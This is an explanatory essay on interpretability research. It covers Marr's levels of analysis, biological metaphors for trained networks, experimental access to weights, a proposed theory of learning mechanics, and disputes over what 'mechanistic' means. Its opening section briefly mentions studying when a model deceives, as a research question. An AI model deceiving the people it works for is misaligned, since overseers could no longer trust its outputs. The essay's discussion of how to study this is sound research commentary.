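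The two approaches can also help each other. He and colleagues recommend three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr, which they illustrate with a cash register:

- At the *computational* level, the machine adds prices.
- At the *algorithmic* level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry when a sum is ten or more.
- At the *implementation* level, gears or silicon carry out those steps.

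Someone would need to know about the gears to predict how the machine would fail if one broke, but might know all about them without ever guessing that the machine was for adding. He and colleagues apply the same scheme to deception. They think interpretability researchers have mostly asked which parts of a network are involved, and have neglected the computational question of what counts as deception and when a model deceives.

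### Grown, not built

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea by comparing training to evolution, since both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. It also compares the team's tools to a microscope. In January 2026, Futurism quoted Josh Batson, a member of the team, as saying that their work was "very much a biological type of analysis" and "not like math or physics".

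The word "grown" is right about the most important point, which is that nobody chooses the final weights. Gradient descent sets them by repeating one rule, which in its simplest form is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇*L*(θ(old))

where θ is the list of all the weights, ∇*L* shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Growth is a less accurate picture of what this rule does. A plant adds cells as it grows, while a network normally has the same number of weights before and after training. "Grown" can also suggest that the process is mysterious. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing about it is hidden, because researchers can record every weight, gradient and activation during training. They say the main difficulty is complexity.

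Evolution is also only a loose comparison. Natural selection acts on a population whose members vary partly through random mutations. Gradient descent usually changes a single network, and it calculates a useful direction for every weight at once. The two do share a limit. Half of a new organ can spread through a population only if it already helps or at least does little harm, and gradient descent is similarly constrained because it follows the local slope of the loss. But what biologists know about populations, mating and extinction has no obvious application to gradient descent.

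### What biological words bring in

In biology, "function" often refers to why a part evolved. The heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but its function is to pump blood, because that helped our ancestors survive. People who say that an attention head is *for* copying names may be making a similar claim about its history without meaning to. Ablation can show that the head copies names now, but not that training developed it because copying names reduced the loss. Some of what a head does may be a by-product, like the sound of the heart.

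Researchers can study a network's history. They can save copies of the weights during training, find when an attention head started to copy names, and check whether the loss on sentences with repeated names fell at the same time. If the network is small, they can also retrain it without such sentences. Simon and colleagues hope that studying training will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology.

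"Organ" suggests a compact part with a job of its own, just as "module" does, so replacing one word with the other would leave the doubtful assumption in place. Biologists also borrow from engineering more generally, when they speak of ion channels, molecular motors, the genetic code and nerve circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues compare features to cells, but warn against taking the analogy too literally, because a cell is well defined, while the definition of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as tools improve. Williams and colleagues note that researchers also use "feature" for two different things: a direction inside a model and the property it represents, such as being a curve or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. In biology, the equivalent distinction is clear, since a light-sensitive cell is obviously different from light. Separating the two senses of "feature" lets researchers ask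 which properties a model represents without assuming anything about where or how it represents them.

A popular account in Futurism likens sparse autoencoders to organoids, miniature organs that biologists grow in a laboratory. An organoid is made of the same kinds of cell as the organ, but a sparse autoencoder isn't a small copy of the network it analyses. It is more like a stain that makes certain structures in a cell visible. The one-layer transformers that researchers train for study are closer to organoids.

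Finally, biological words suggest a living subject. An organism keeps itself alive, repairs itself and can be healthy or ill, whereas a language model has no metabolism, and its weights normally stay the same while people use it. Psychological words can also suggest a living subject. Lindsey and colleagues put "in its head" in quotation marks when they describe steps that Claude takes, and explain that they mean steps within a single pass through the network, but a reader who forgets the explanation may imagine someone thinking.

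### Better access than biologists have

Whatever the words, interpretability researchers can do experiments that biologists can't.

| Experiment | In a living brain or cell | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Read every connection and its strength | Not possible in a whole brain | Possible for anyone who has the weights |
| Record everything that happens | Possible only for a small part at a time | Possible for every activation |
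| Repeat an experiment exactly | Not possible, because the subject changes | Possible with the same input and settings |
| Change one part and nothing else | Difficult, often with side effects | Possible to any precision |
| Repeat the history that produced it | Possible on a small scale with microbes | Possible, but very expensive for large models |

Kästner and Crook cite this access to answer the objection that biologists don't fully understand the brain either. They add that developers can design networks to be easier to study. But outside researchers can't do most of these experiments on a company's closed model, because they don't have the weights.

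Even complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding. Biologists have mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map alone wasn't enough to explain the worm's behaviour. The map shows which neurons are connected, but doesn't fully show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. An artificial network's weights do include this information, so the worm is only a partial comparison. The microprocessor is a better one, because complete access to the chip still wasn't enough to understand it.

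### A physics of learning

Simon and colleagues predict a theory of "learning mechanics", which would describe mathematically how networks change during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move. They give interpretability the role of biology and add psychology as a third level, for the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals.

Parts of such a theory already exist. For example, engineers must choose a learning rate before they train a model, and a poor choice can waste an expensive training run. In the usual setup, the best value changes with the width of the network. Theorists worked out how to scale the learning rate and the starting weights with width so that the best setting stays almost the same. Engineers can then find it on a small model and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory, which concerns very wide networks,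 doesn't fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths.

Results like this one describe a network through a few overall quantities, as temperature and pressure describe a gas. They can't explain why a model answers "Anna". Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will not answer questions about meaning by itself. Their reason is that nobody can write a formula that determines from a photograph's pixels whether it shows a cat or a dog, which is why people train networks to do it.

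The theory could still help researchers choose between metaphors. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make: features are directions, circuits occupy particular parts of a network, only a few features matter on each input, and complex computations consist of simpler ones. They hope to derive when each assumption is true from the data and the training process. A theory that predicted which behaviours have a compact circuit would be much more useful than a new name for circuits. But they list even the formal definition of a feature as an open problem.

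### Mechanisms that are not machines

The critics' objection to clockwork assumes that a mechanism is a kind of machine. Philosophers of science use the word more broadly. In "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as entities and activities, organised so that they regularly produce a certain result. One of their main examples was how a nerve cell passes a signal to the next:

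1. An electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell and opens channels in its membrane.
2. Calcium flows in and causes small sacs to release a chemical.
3. The chemical drifts across a narrow gap and binds to the second cell.
4. The second cell becomes more or less likely to fire.

The entities include the channels, the calcium and the chemical, and the activities include opening, drifting and binding. Nobody designed any of them, much of the movement is random, and the same chemical does other jobs elsewhere in the body. But the account still explains how the signal crosses the gap and how a drug could block it. If this counts as a mechanism, a network can have mechanisms without having replaceable parts, sharp boundaries or a blueprint.

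Williams and colleagues use this definition to answer the charge that interpretability is reductionist. Mechanisms can contain smaller mechanisms, and no single level is the real one. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or explain how it happens, and both accounts are mechanistic. Similarly, an explanation in terms of representations across thousands of neurons can be as mechanistic as one in terms of single neurons, if it shows what causes what.

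Such a broad definition tells us little about any particular network, because almost anything with interacting parts has mechanisms in this sense. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept that language models have them and still doubt that people will ever be able to describe them. It is more useful to ask how many parts a mechanism has, whether it works the same way on different prompts, and whether anyone can describe it briefly. Williams and colleagues note that some philosophers also doubt whether mechanistic explanation suits neuroscience and psychology, and that much of this dispute depends on how broadly people define a mechanism.

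Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* if it matches the network's intermediate steps at each layer as well as its final answer. The schoolbook method and the method that Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use both give 95 for 36 + 59, but only the second could match the steps inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assume that each network contains one ideal explanation for researchers to find. The tiny XOR network has many incompatible explanations, which is evidence against this assumption. If researchers can choose what counts as a step, a network may match more than one explanation.

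### A method or a community?

People sometimes use "mechanistic" in none of these senses. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a strict causal meaning, a social meaning that refers to a particular community, and two broader ones. The broad technical meaning covers any study of a network's internals, and the broad cultural meaning covers all research on interpreting AI.

The community grew out of the work on image classifiers and moved to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside language research and worried that AI could threaten human survival. They mostly shared their results on blogs and forums. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, and some complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing their methods. Many in the older group later adopted the newcomers' label, partly because it attracted students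 and funding.

This history has produced some odd classifications. A guide by Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, an editing method whose own paper relied on activation patching. Some stricter definitions of the term would exclude famous examples. One definition requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads are only part of an explanation by that standard, because they don't show how the model detects that a sequence is repeating.

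The same ambiguity affects the dispute over complexity. Representation engineering is mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it studies activations. It can also be mechanistic in the strict sense when researchers change a representation and trace the effects. Hendrycks and Hiscott present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability because they use that term for research that starts from neurons and circuits. If a funder followed their advice to spend less on "mechanistic interpretability" but used the broad definition, it would also cut funding for representation engineering, which they recommend.
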